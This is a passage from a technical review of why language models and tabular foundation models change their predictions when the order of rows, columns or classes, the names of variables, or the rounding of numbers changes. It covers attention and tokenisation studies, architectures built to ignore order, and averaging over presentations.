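where $\text{Attn}(o,p)$ is the attention weight from $o$ to $p$, averaged over the 32 attention calculations that the model runs in parallel. They computed similar sums for the name and the values of each variable across all the examples.

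The first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle. Within each example, names and values near the beginning or end also received more. This U-shaped pattern appeared again with 20 different examples. When the researchers shuffled the columns so that X4 came first and X7 last, the U-shape remained, and the variables now at the ends received the extra attention. Chowdhury describes something similar in ordinary text, where each stretch between two boundaries has its own smaller U-shape.

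The shuffle is good evidence that position affects attention, but it does not establish that attention affects the prediction, so Liu and colleagues call uneven attention a "plausible explanation". A large attention weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is short or points in a direction that barely affects the later layers. The effect of reversing the examples is also hard to explain this way. A symmetric U-shape would give each example as much attention after the reversal as before, yet reversal changed Llama's error by up to 9.7%. The U-shape can hardly explain the effect of renaming columns either, because the new names stay in the same places as the old ones. That effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini, whose attention weights are not public.

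To show that attention causes the sensitivity to row order, an experimenter would have to change the attention while keeping the prompt fixed. They could force the model to give every example the same total attention weight, then check whether its predictions for two row orders become more similar.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, ran this kind of experiment on reading comprehension. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and four options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which was about as low as with no passage. They attribute the drop to the causal mask, because the vectors for the options cannot contain information from a passage that comes after them.

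Models that read the whole prompt without a mask showed a gap of 2.3 points or less between the two orders, though these models also differ in their training. In the masked models, blocking attention from the options to the passage reduced passage-first accuracy to 42.5%. This is lower than passage-last accuracy, even though the options can't attend to the passage in either case, so the block must have also reduced accuracy in some other way. Copying the options' vectors from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt is a cleaner test, and it raised accuracy by 6.0 points, about two fifths of the gap. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

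A table pasted into a prompt has the same asymmetry. The vectors for house 5 can contain information from all the other houses, but those for house 1 cannot contain any from houses 2 to 5. If the question is placed above the table, its vectors cannot contain any information from the table. The shift in attention that Dong and colleagues observed in their match-attendance example is weaker evidence, because they measured attention from the words of the answer, and a model writing a different answer will naturally attend to different cells.

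Extra training on tables does not seem to remove these patterns. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that models such as TableGPT2 give more attention to the table than the general models they come from do, but distribute it in much the same way.

### The division into tokens

Reordering columns leaves the tokens of most cells intact, but new names and rounded numbers replace them. If the division into tokens matters in itself, dividing the same characters differently should produce different answers. Experimenters can test this because a vocabulary usually allows many divisions of the same word. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) explains that the text stays identical in such a test, so only the division can account for a difference.

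Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, randomly split the text of 20 benchmarks into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 73%. The models had never seen these splits in training, so an ordinary renaming, which produces ordinary tokens, should be easier to handle. The averages may still hide changes in individual answers.

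Large numbers are more vulnerable. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes `100` | `000` | `0`. The token `100` stands for a million here but for a hundred thousand in 100000. Grouping from the right, as in `1` | `000` | `000`, gives each group a fixed place value. This change alone raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers.

After a decimal point, grouping digits from the left already gives fixed place values, so the simulated data of Liu and colleagues largely avoid this problem. However, rounding these data from 15 decimal places to 10 also slightly shifts the position of everything that follows each number. With tokens of up to three digits, 15 decimal places take five tokens and 10 take four, so each rounded number is one token shorter.

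How the model's own output is split into tokens may matter more than how its input is split. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), small transformers learned three-digit addition with the numbers split in different ways in the input and output, and most of the effect came from the output. Reordering or renaming columns does not change how the model's answer is split, so tokenisation may do more to make language models poor at predicting numbers than to make them sensitive to presentation.

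### Associations from pretraining

Meaningful names carry associations. In experiments by Ma, Chen and colleagues, swapping two informative names reversed the predicted relation. If associations are the cause, predictions should move in the direction the name suggests, whereas the other causes should move them in no particular direction.

This does little to explain the effect of changing "X0" to "First_Variable", since neither name suggests that the variable raises or lowers the outcome. The model might still associate the new names with a different kind of document, but the names also contain different tokens, and possibly more of them. A tester could separate these explanations by trying dozens of meaningless naming styles that all use the same number of tokens. If the predictions then stopped changing, the length of the names would be the likely cause.

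Models might also perform better with layouts that were common in their training. Ok and Lee tested this by comparing nine base models with versions trained to follow instructions, on the assumption that instruction data mostly put the passage first. The gap between the two orders was nearly the same in both groups. Five worked examples in the unfamiliar order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results are evidence against the idea that familiarity from instruction training causes the gap, but the base models may already have become familiar with the passage-first order from ordinary text.

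Numbers have associations too. Leading digits in real data are more often small than large, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) argues that number tokens in pretraining text are therefore very unevenly distributed, and investigates the resulting bias towards some digits. Such a bias could make a prediction depend on the unit of measurement, because changing the unit can change the digits.

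### Rounding errors and the noise floor

Some variation in a model's output comes from rounding, not from the prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

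*LLM-42* (2026) describes how a server processes requests from several people together, in batches of varying size. The graphics processors add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the calculations for the same prompt can differ slightly. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting text can differ even when the model always picks the most probable token.

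A difference in the last digit matters only if two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs that agreed up to a certain word. One run then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the replies differed from that word on.

The team ran four open models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always picking the most probable token. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 runs, in percentage points, for two of the models. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit one.

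| Model and test | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, which give small differences many chances to grow. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

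A predicted price takes only a few tokens, which should keep the noise floor lower, and on fixed equipment the noise can disappear. Liu and colleagues got exactly the same predictions when they repeated a run with Llama-3-8B, so rounding in the server cannot explain that model's sensitivity of up to about 10%. Near-ties also matter for the other causes, because a shift in position or a new token may change the calculation only slightly and still change the answer if two options were almost equal. This fits the finding of Zhang, Ye and Zha that rewriting a table mostly changes the classification of borderline rows.

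### Tracing a changed answer through the layers

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, traced the effect of a harmless change through three open models. They rewrote 677 grade-school mathematics problems, replacing the people's names in 341 and changing how numbers were written in the other 336, as in "5 dollars" for "$5". A flip is a case where a model solved the original problem but not the rewritten one.

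| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs | Failures recovered by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

These rates count only changes from right to wrong, and there is no baseline from repeated runs. The 63.1% rate is surprisingly high for such a mild change. A program read each answer after a marker in the reply, so some flips may be changes in answer format. How the models split numbers into tokens does not explain the ranking. Mistral-7B has the highest flip rate and Qwen2.5-7B the lowest, but according to *Benford's Curse* both use one token per digit.

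Han and colleagues used the logit lens, which computes the token a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, to find where predictions for the two versions diverge. In pairs that flipped, the predictions diverged about two layers earlier than in stable pairs. In Mistral, the divergence in flipped pairs was 1.7 times as large as in stable pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. The divergence in flipped pairs grew less consistently in Qwen, increasing at only half of the steps between layers. Even in Mistral, the share of steps at which the divergence grew was a weak predictor of flips, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

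Activation patching goes further by changing the model's vectors during a run. The experimenter runs the model on the original problem and saves its vectors, then runs it on the rewritten problem and, at one layer, replaces the vectors of the changed tokens with the saved ones. If the answer becomes correct, the harmful difference was in those vectors at that layer. Han and colleagues tried this at each layer for 60 flipped problems per model. The last column of the table shows the results.

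In Llama, an experimenter can usually intercept the harmful effect of a prompt change at some point in the network. Han and colleagues conclude that failures in the other two models are spread over many layers and parts of the network, but those results are harder to interpret. If two prompts line up token by token, overwriting every differing token near the start of the network almost restores the original prompt, so the right answer should usually return. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can misalign the later tokens, so some of the failed recoveries may come from the method.

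Another test switched off one part of one layer at a time. In Qwen, switching off a single feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, restored the right answer in 29 of 60 cases. Some of these recoveries may be luck, because a case counted if this worked at any of the 28 layers, and any disturbance can change the output when two answers have nearly equal scores.

The experiments cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two kinds of rewriting. They also provide no simple repair, because patching needs the vectors from a prompt that already works, which a user does not have. Adding an average correction to every problem instead fixed 12% of Llama's failures and 5 to 7% of the other models' failures.

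### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach the same problem through calculus. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be a model's internal vectors at some layer for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the next token $y$. If the vectors are close, the change in log probability is approximately the gradient (how steeply the log probability changes with $h$) multiplied by the difference $h_1 - h_0$. A product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, which gives

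$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the vectors are 5 apart, the log probability can differ by at most about 0.5, which is a factor of about 1.65 in the probability.

The bound guarantees stable answers only if its right-hand side is small. In 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the right-hand side grew through the layers because the distance between the vectors increased faster than the gradient shrank. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance rose from almost 0 to about 70. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same class closer together in most of its layers. They conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning farther apart.

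The contrast between the image network and the language models is less clear than it looks. The comparison uses vectors scaled to length one for the image network but raw distances for the language models, so some of the growth may reflect longer vectors. The approximation also holds only for nearby vectors, so it is least reliable where the distance is large. A high bound allows a large change in the output but does not imply one, because two vectors can differ in ways that do not affect the output.

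They also overwrote the vectors for one prompt with those for the other. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between the prompts was 2.49 before overwriting, a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, and overwriting three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This confirms that the vectors carry the difference, as they must in some form because the model computes its output from them, but it does not explain why the vectors separate.

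Typing errors usually moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest that this is because typing errors break words into unfamiliar tokens. They also found that the template around a question usually affected the model's scores for the next token more than the question did. However, some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others with the last option, so a letter is a more natural next token after some templates than after others.

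### How much of this applies to tables

None of these three internal studies used tables, but the position mechanism certainly applies to them. A table in a prompt passes through the same mask and position encoding as any other text, and without that mask and encoding, reordering the table could not affect the model. The theory does not predict how large the effect will be or which way a price will move. The other causes depend on what has changed. The table below compares the five changes that Liu and colleagues tested.

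| Change | Position | Division into tokens | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column order | yes | no | possibly, if early columns seem more important |
| Row order | yes | no | possibly, if the order suggests a trend |
| Names | slightly, if their length changes | yes | yes |
| Rounding | slightly | yes | unlikely |
| Format | yes | yes | yes |

Column order is the best place to look for a cause, because reordering columns changes little else. It would also suit patching better than the mathematics problems did, since every token in one version has an exact counterpart in the other. Han and colleagues had their best results with Llama-3-8B, the model in which Liu and colleagues measured attention. An experimenter could copy the vectors of one column at a time from the original version to the shuffled one and see which columns' vectors restore the original prediction.

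The effect of neutral names remains largely unexplained. Renaming hardly changes the position of anything, and it is unclear why it affected GPT-4o-mini much more than Llama-3-8B.

These causes also don't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 lost accuracy as tables gained columns. Claude could still copy an answer from a single column of a wide table, even though wide tables have more middle columns for the model to neglect. It may have had difficulty combining many columns into one prediction. If so, even a model that ignored column order completely would have the same difficulty.

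## Building invariance into the architecture

Linear regression ignores column order because of its formula, whatever data it learns from. A neural network is also guaranteed to ignore the order of rows, or of columns, if every step of its calculation treats them alike. Ordinary language models do not meet this condition because they use position encodings and a causal mask, but a network designed for tables can omit both.

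### From sums to attention

The simplest network of this kind, for a set of items $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, has the form

$$f(\{x_1, \ldots, x_n\}) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i)\Big).$$

The function $\phi$ turns each item into a vector, the network adds up the vectors, and $\rho$ turns the total into the output. Reordering the items only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output stays the same. Suppose $\phi(x) = (1, x, x^2)$. For the areas of the five priced houses, the total is $(5, 540, 62000)$, and $\rho$ can use it to compute a mean of 108 and a standard deviation of about 27. In practice $\phi$ and $\rho$ are small networks, and training determines which quantities are added up.

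Here the items affect each other only through the total. Attention without position encodings or a mask lets them interact before they are combined. As the previous section explained, reordering the tokens then only reorders their final vectors, so averaging those vectors makes the output invariant to token order.

An architecture for tables has to account for both row order and column order. Most recent tabular models alternate between attention among the cells of a row and attention among the cells of a column, according to *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Alternating also takes much less computation than letting every cell attend to every other. For a table of 1,000 rows and 20 columns, it requires about 20 million attention weights instead of 400 million.

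Without positions, the network needs another way to tell columns apart. *TabK* (Bakhtyari, Mazoure and colleagues, 2026) uses the distribution of each column's values in a network that estimates how many clusters a table's rows form. The network describes each column by evenly spaced quantiles, from the minimum to the maximum, and turns these into an identity vector. It adds this vector to every cell in the column, averages the cells of each row, and applies attention across the rows. Bakhtyari and colleagues prove that reordering the rows or columns does not change the output. On 50 real datasets, the network's estimates were off by 1.04 clusters on average, compared with 2.14 for the next best method.

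The design cannot distinguish two columns with the same distribution. Both get the same identity vector, so swapping their values within a single row leaves that row's vector unchanged. Whether this matters depends on the task, but it can matter a great deal for prediction.

### TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined three models on 49 classification datasets.

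The alternating attention in TabPFNv2, the model by Hollmann and colleagues described at the start, would make predictions independent of row and column order, but the released version also processes columns in pairs and adds a position vector to each pair. TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single vector and then applies attention among the rows. It marks column positions with a rotary encoding and places each column in several groups by circular shifts, which treat the last column as adjacent to the first (*TabICLv2*, 2026). Mitra keeps a vector for every cell, uses the same embedding for all columns, stores each row's label in an extra cell and encodes no positions.

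| Model | Row order | Column order | Class order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | respected | broken by position vectors, pairing and preprocessing | broken by class codes and a fixed output layer |
| TabICLv2 | respected | broken by rotary encoding and circular grouping | broken by class codes and a fixed output layer |
| Mitra | respected | respected | broken by a separate vector for each class |

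In tests, reordering the rows changed none of the classes that TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 predicted. For Mitra, reordering rows or columns changed the predicted probabilities by less than 0.3 percentage points on average and left at least 99.5% of the predicted classes the same. Biloš and colleagues attribute these changes to rounding. However, the largest change within a dataset averaged 1 to 3 points, which seems large for rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

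Mitra is also robust to some monotone rescalings, because it first converts values to quantiles. On 24 of the datasets, replacing every value by its rank within the column lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Mitra, 8.0 for TabPFNv2 and 10.1 for TabICLv2. Ranks discard the distances between values, so this change is not strictly irrelevant, and some of the loss in the other two models may be legitimate. But a soft-exponential rescaling, which also preserves order, lowered Mitra's accuracy by 2.5 points, about as much as it did for the other two.

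The study leaves out later versions of TabPFN, partly because of their licences. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) describes TabPFN-3 as embedding columns and then aggregating rows, which is closer to TabICL's design than to TabPFNv2's, so the results below may not hold for the newest models.

### How much column order matters in practice

Biloš and colleagues report that column order changed accuracy by up to 8 points. They ran three column orders on each of five random splits into training and test rows, and took the difference between the best and worst accuracy. For TabPFNv2, the median difference across datasets was 2.7 points and the largest was 8.0, on a dataset about printing faults. For TabICLv2, the median was 1.5 points and the largest was 5.3.

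These numbers probably overstate the effect of column order, because the 15 runs also differ in their test rows. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, TabPFNv2's accuracy varied by 7.5 points, but reordering the columns changed at most about 7% of its predictions on average. Column order alone could produce a 7.5-point difference only if nearly every changed prediction moved accuracy in the same direction. Across all datasets, reordering left 98.2% of the predicted classes the same in both models.

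Liu and colleagues measured TabPFN's sensitivity on their simulated numbers, using the default settings and averaging over 100 datasets. The table gives the percentage change in mean absolute error.

| Change | 10 rows | 20 rows | 500 rows | 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column order | 2.83 | 3.04 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| Rounding | 1.16 | 1.64 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Row order | 0.76 | 1.36 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

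With ten rows, reversing their order had changed GPT-4o-mini's error by 69%. With 4,000 rows, TabPFN's error was 0.088, so a change of 0.75% is less than 0.001, in data whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Liu and colleagues reply that the size doesn't matter because none of the change comes from TabPFN's own randomness. When they reran it on identical input, it gave identical predictions. This is a fair criticism of the design but a weak reason not to use TabPFN, because no one could notice a difference that small in data this noisy.

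The row-order figures are surprising because the architecture ignores row order. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since a count of unchanged classes can miss small changes in the predictions that a numeric error measure detects. The sensitivity may come from the software around the network. Biloš and colleagues mention a "row signature" in TabPFNv2, which they could switch off without losing accuracy, but neither study tested whether it explains the sensitivity.

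### Class order

All three models' predictions can change when the classes are renumbered. Arbel and colleagues show this effect in the first version of TabPFN, using nine training points on a square grid, each from a different class. They numbered the classes in three ways, and the model produced visibly different class boundaries each time.

They also work out what this costs. Let $f^{\text{equi}}$ be the average of a model's predictions over all class orders, with the classes put back in their original places before averaging. Under the squared error, and if the data have no preferred class order, the model's expected error is that of $f^{\text{equi}}$ plus an "equivariance gap",

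$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| f - f^{\text{equi}} \big\|^2,$$

which is never negative. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.7 when red is the first of two classes and 0.5 when it is the second. The average is 0.6. Each prediction differs from the average by 0.1 for red and 0.1 for blue, so the gap is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the right answer is red, the squared errors are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34, and the error of the average is 0.32. If the right answer is blue, the errors are larger but the difference is again 0.02.

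Averaging over every class order is impractical with many classes, since nine classes already have 362,880 orders. Arbel and colleagues propose EquiTabPFN, a model that does not need this averaging. The first TabPFN multiplies a row's label by a matrix with a separate column for each class. EquiTabPFN instead gives every class its own token, made with the same vector for all classes, and applies attention both among these tokens and among the rows. The calculation does not depend on the order of the classes, so renumbering them only renumbers the predictions. The design also removes the fixed limit on the number of classes.

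Biloš and colleagues give existing models the same property without retraining them. Their one-versus-all wrapper turns a problem with $C$ classes into $C$ yes-or-no problems, such as "red or not?", runs the model on each and picks the class with the strongest yes. Renumbering the classes changes only the order of the runs. On 21 datasets with more than two classes, the predicted class was the same under every numbering they tried, with no loss of accuracy. The wrapper needs $C$ runs instead of one, so with ten classes TabPFNv2 takes about ten seconds instead of one.

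### Removing column positions from a trained model

To address column order, Biloš and colleagues edited the trained networks. In TabPFNv2, they set the weights that produce the position vectors to zero and kept a constant term. In the two versions of TabICL, they removed the rotary encoding. Each edit covers different reorderings, and the table shows how many for data with ten columns, which can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

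| Edited model | Reorderings covered | Orders covered | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | swapping the two columns of a pair, and moving whole pairs | 3,840 | 0.854, 0.854 |
| TabICLv2 | circular shifts, which move columns from the end to the front | 10 | 0.864, 0.862 |
| TabICLv1 | any | 3,628,800 | 0.851, 0.697 |

So the two edits with almost no downside make the models invariant to only a small share of column reorderings. Moving a column into another pair in TabPFNv2, or swapping two neighbouring columns of a wide table in TabICLv2, can still change the prediction. In checks on synthetic data, the edited TabPFNv2 passed only six of nine tests even for reorderings that keep the pairs together, and neither edited model passed any test with arbitrary orders. The paper's closing claim that both models allow a "one-line edit to exact column invariance" is therefore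 too strong.

The TabPFNv2 edit also changed predictions by at most 0.001. If the position weights contribute so little, most of the sensitivity described above must come from the pairing and the preprocessing, which the edit leaves in place.

### The cost of ignoring order within a row

TabICLv1 became fully invariant and lost 15 points. Its accuracy on one dataset of handwritten digits fell from 97% to 39%. A small example shows how ignoring column order can reduce accuracy this much.

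Suppose a table has three columns that contain only zeros and ones, and the label equals the first column. There are eight possible rows. If a model's description of a row stays the same however we reorder the row's values, the model must give the same answer for every row in an orbit (all the reorderings of a given row).

| Orbit | Correct labels | Most that one answer can get right |
|---|---|---|
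| 000 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

The best possible total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 of 8 rows, or 75%, however large the network and however long its training. In general, for $m$ such columns and a label rule $y$, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{O} \max_{c \in \{0,1\}} \big|\{x \in O : y(x) = c\}\big|,$$

where the sum runs over the orbits $O$. With ten columns it falls to about 62%, not much better than guessing. If the label is instead the majority value in the row, every orbit has a single label and the limit is 100%. Ignoring order costs nothing when the label ignores it too.

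Mitra's predictions do not depend on column order, but the limit does not apply to it because its invariance is joint, as described earlier, with the same reordering applied to the labelled rows and the query. Suppose the labelled rows are 100 with label 1, 010 with label 0 and 001 with label 0. A rule could count, for each column, how many labelled rows have a value equal to their label, and then copy the query's value from the column with the highest count. The first column matches three times and the others once each, so the rule copies the first column and gets all eight rows right. If we reorder the columns in both the labelled rows and the query, the matching column moves and the rule copies from its new position. Changing only the query from 100 to 010 is not a joint reordering, so the answer can change from 1 to 0.

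This escape works only if the labelled rows distinguish the columns. If the only labelled rows were 000 with label 0 and 111 with label 1, all three columns would match the labels equally well. Reordering the columns would leave these rows unchanged, so a jointly invariant model would have to treat 100 and 010 alike. This is no real loss, because no method could tell from these rows which column matters.

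A network can use this freedom only if the labels reach it before it mixes the columns. TabICLv1 compresses each row into one vector before adding the labels, so without position encodings, columns with the same distribution become indistinguishable. The standard test case is a balance-scale dataset, which gives a weight and a distance for each side. All four columns take the same five values equally often, and swapping left and right changes the label from "tips left" to "tips right". Removing the rotary encoding lowered TabICLv1's accuracy on this dataset from 99% to 49%, while Mitra, which has no position encoding, reached 96%.

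TabICLv2 still works after the same edit because its circular grouping distinguishes the columns. When Biloš and colleagues removed the grouping as well, the model lost 50 points on a similar artificial dataset with 12 columns, even though it receives the labels early. They suspect that TabICL is fragile here because it compresses rows. TabPFNv2, which does not compress them, lost only 7 to 12 points when they removed both of its safeguards.

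This fault is an example of excessive invariance, in which a model gives the same output for inputs with different correct answers. The contrast sets described earlier can reveal it, but invariance tests cannot.

### Training an invariant model from scratch

Removing a component from a trained network is a harsh test because the remaining weights were trained with it. Biloš and colleagues therefore retrained TabICLv1 from scratch in four versions, with and without the rotary encoding, each with either the usual output layer or one that respects class order.

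| Rotary encoding | Respects class order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.829 |
| no | no | 0.821 |
| yes | yes | 0.826 |
| no | yes | 0.803 |

The model retrained without the rotary encoding lost 0.8 points, compared with 15.4 when the researchers removed the encoding after training. The two tests used different datasets, but a difference this large suggests that most of the 15.4-point loss came from removing the encoding without retraining. The model with both invariances lost 2.6 points, more than the sum of the losses from each alone. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

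Mitra's average accuracy of 0.860, between TabPFNv2's 0.854 and TabICLv2's 0.864, suggests that column invariance need not reduce accuracy. But Mitra is also larger, with 76 million weights compared with 7 million for TabPFNv2 and 28 million for TabICLv2, and *Mitra* (2025) attributes much of the model's quality to its carefully chosen mixture of artificial training tables. Even so, the result shows that a column-invariant model can be competitive. With the one-versus-all wrapper, Mitra's predictions were almost perfectly invariant to all three orders on 24 datasets, and its accuracy was unchanged at 0.841, so the problem of order is close to solved for prediction from a plain table of numbers.

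### Sets inside a language model's prompt

A language model can't simply drop positions, because word order matters within a cell, a heading or a question. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, remove only the order among items that form a set, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. Their method changes a trained model in four steps:

1. Remove the position encoding.
2. Remove the causal mask within the prompt.
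3. Number the tokens again, but start every option from the same position.
4. Stop tokens in one option from attending to tokens in another option of the same set.

The first two steps alone make the model invariant to the order of all words, so the third restores word order within each option. Without the fourth, the model could not match each price to its area. Suppose a prompt contains the set "area 70 price 176" and "area 150 price 389". After the third step, 70 and 150 share one position, and 176 and 389 share another. If we exchange the two prices, the prompt still contains the same tokens at the same positions, so the model must give the same answer to "What does the house of 70 m² cost?" in both cases. The fourth step prevents this by letting 176 attend only to the area in its own option.

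Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2B, at several stages of this conversion and tested it on ARC-Challenge. "Worst order" is the worst-case score defined earlier, taken over all orders of the options. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Version | Average over orders | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| After step 3 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
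| After step 4 | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The second row shows excessive invariance, with predictions that are perfectly stable but barely better than guessing. The finished version is just as stable, and its accuracy is slightly higher than the ordinary model's average. Across five models and four benchmarks, it beat the ordinary model in 18 of 20 comparisons with random orders and in all 20 with the worst order. The guarantee holds only if the model runs in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding differences otherwise add up from layer to layer.

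The method needs further training, and Egressy and Stühmer trained a separate model for each benchmark. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) describes similar changes to the mask and positions that work without training, though its authors expected some loss of quality because the parallel parts cannot exchange information. *RoToR* (2025) describes PINE, a method that avoids this restriction. For each item, PINE rearranges the calculation as if that item came last, so that the item can attend to all the others.

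Egressy and Stühmer's scheme could treat each row of a table as an option, but the columns within a row also form a set, and the scheme does not cover sets within sets. *Segment-driven Structural Induction and Semantic Alignment for Heterogeneous Tabular Representation* (2026) handles the columns in a table encoder by restarting the position count at each heading-value pair. It also adds a vector for the column to every token in the pair, which links the value to its heading without a mask.

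However, changing a causal model after its main training may not be enough. *From Table to Cell* (2026) gave four models the same tables in five row orders and measured how well their attention picked out the relevant cells. Attention stayed steady only in models trained without a causal mask from the start. This result is about attention rather than answers, and none of the models had Set-LLM's built-in guarantee.

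Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models*, leave the language model as it is and add a second network, TAMO, that reads the table's structure. TAMO represents each cell as a point and each row and column as a group of points. In every layer it updates a group's vector from its cells and then each cell's vector from its groups, using functions that ignore order. It averages the result into one vector and places this before the text of the table. With Llama 2 7B as the language model, the percentages of correct answers were:

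| Test | Text only, model frozen | With TAMO, model frozen | Text only, fine-tuned | With TAMO, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructQA | 37.8 | 59.1 | 62.7 | 71.6 |
| WikiSQL | 61.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 | 85.9 |
| WikiTQ | 29.9 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 45.8 |

GPT-4.1 scored 60.3% on StructQA and 68.1% on WikiTQ without training on either test. TAMO helps most when the language model stays frozen, and after full fine-tuning it adds only 2.5 points on WikiTQ.

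It is unclear how much of the gain comes from invariance. The prompt still contains the table as ordinary text, so the complete system remains sensitive to order. Li and colleagues did find its answers more consistent after shuffling than those of the text-only versions. The system needs the text, because the structural vector alone failed on tests that require written answers. Three of the five kinds of question in StructQA also identify a row by its number. Unless those numbers are in the table's cells, a network that ignores row order can't identify the third row, and the language model has to use the text to find it.

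## Reducing sensitivity by training, averaging, fixed formats and code

Most people cannot rebuild the language model they use, but they can make its answers less sensitive to irrelevant input changes. They can ask the same question in several forms and combine the answers, put every table into one standard format first, or have the model write a program instead of an answer. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also train it further.

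### Averaging over presentations

Suppose a model's price for house 6 depends on the column order. We can ask for the price under every order and take the average:

$$f^\circ(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of orders, six for the three features of a house. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, call this step symmetrisation. If someone hands us the table with two columns swapped, we run the same six tables in a different sequence and get the same average. The result is exactly invariant however sensitive the model is, apart from any random variation in its replies.

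The average also comes with a limit on its error. If the true price is $y$ and the orders give the predictions $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, then

$$\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i - y\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} |p_i - y|.$$

When predictions miss the true price on opposite sides, averaging them partly cancels the misses, and when they miss on the same side, the average prediction is off by the average of their misses. The error of the average is therefore never more than the average of the errors, and the same is true for every convex measure of error. Lyle and colleagues prove the general result, and *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) contains a recent version of the proof.

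In the row-order test of Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had an average error of 0.8749 with ten examples in their original order and 1.4803 with the same examples reversed. If we averaged the two predictions for each test row, the error would be at most

$$\frac{0.8749 + 1.4803}{2} \approx 1.178.$$

The inequality does not guarantee the better figure of 0.8749. The error of the averaged prediction cannot fall below about 0.303, because if one prediction misses by $d$ more than the other, their average misses by at least $d/2$. Its exact value between 0.303 and 1.178 depends on how often the two predictions fall on opposite sides of the true value, which we can't work out from the published averages.

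Averaging over both orders protects against a bad order but may do worse than a good one, so it could hurt a user whose examples always arrive in the better order. The theory assumes that a user gets both orders equally often, in which case averaging cannot make results worse on average.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes that, for squared error, the gain from averaging is exactly the variance of the predictions across orders. Averaging therefore helps little when the predictions barely change with order. The equivariance gap in the previous section is the same quantity for class orders.

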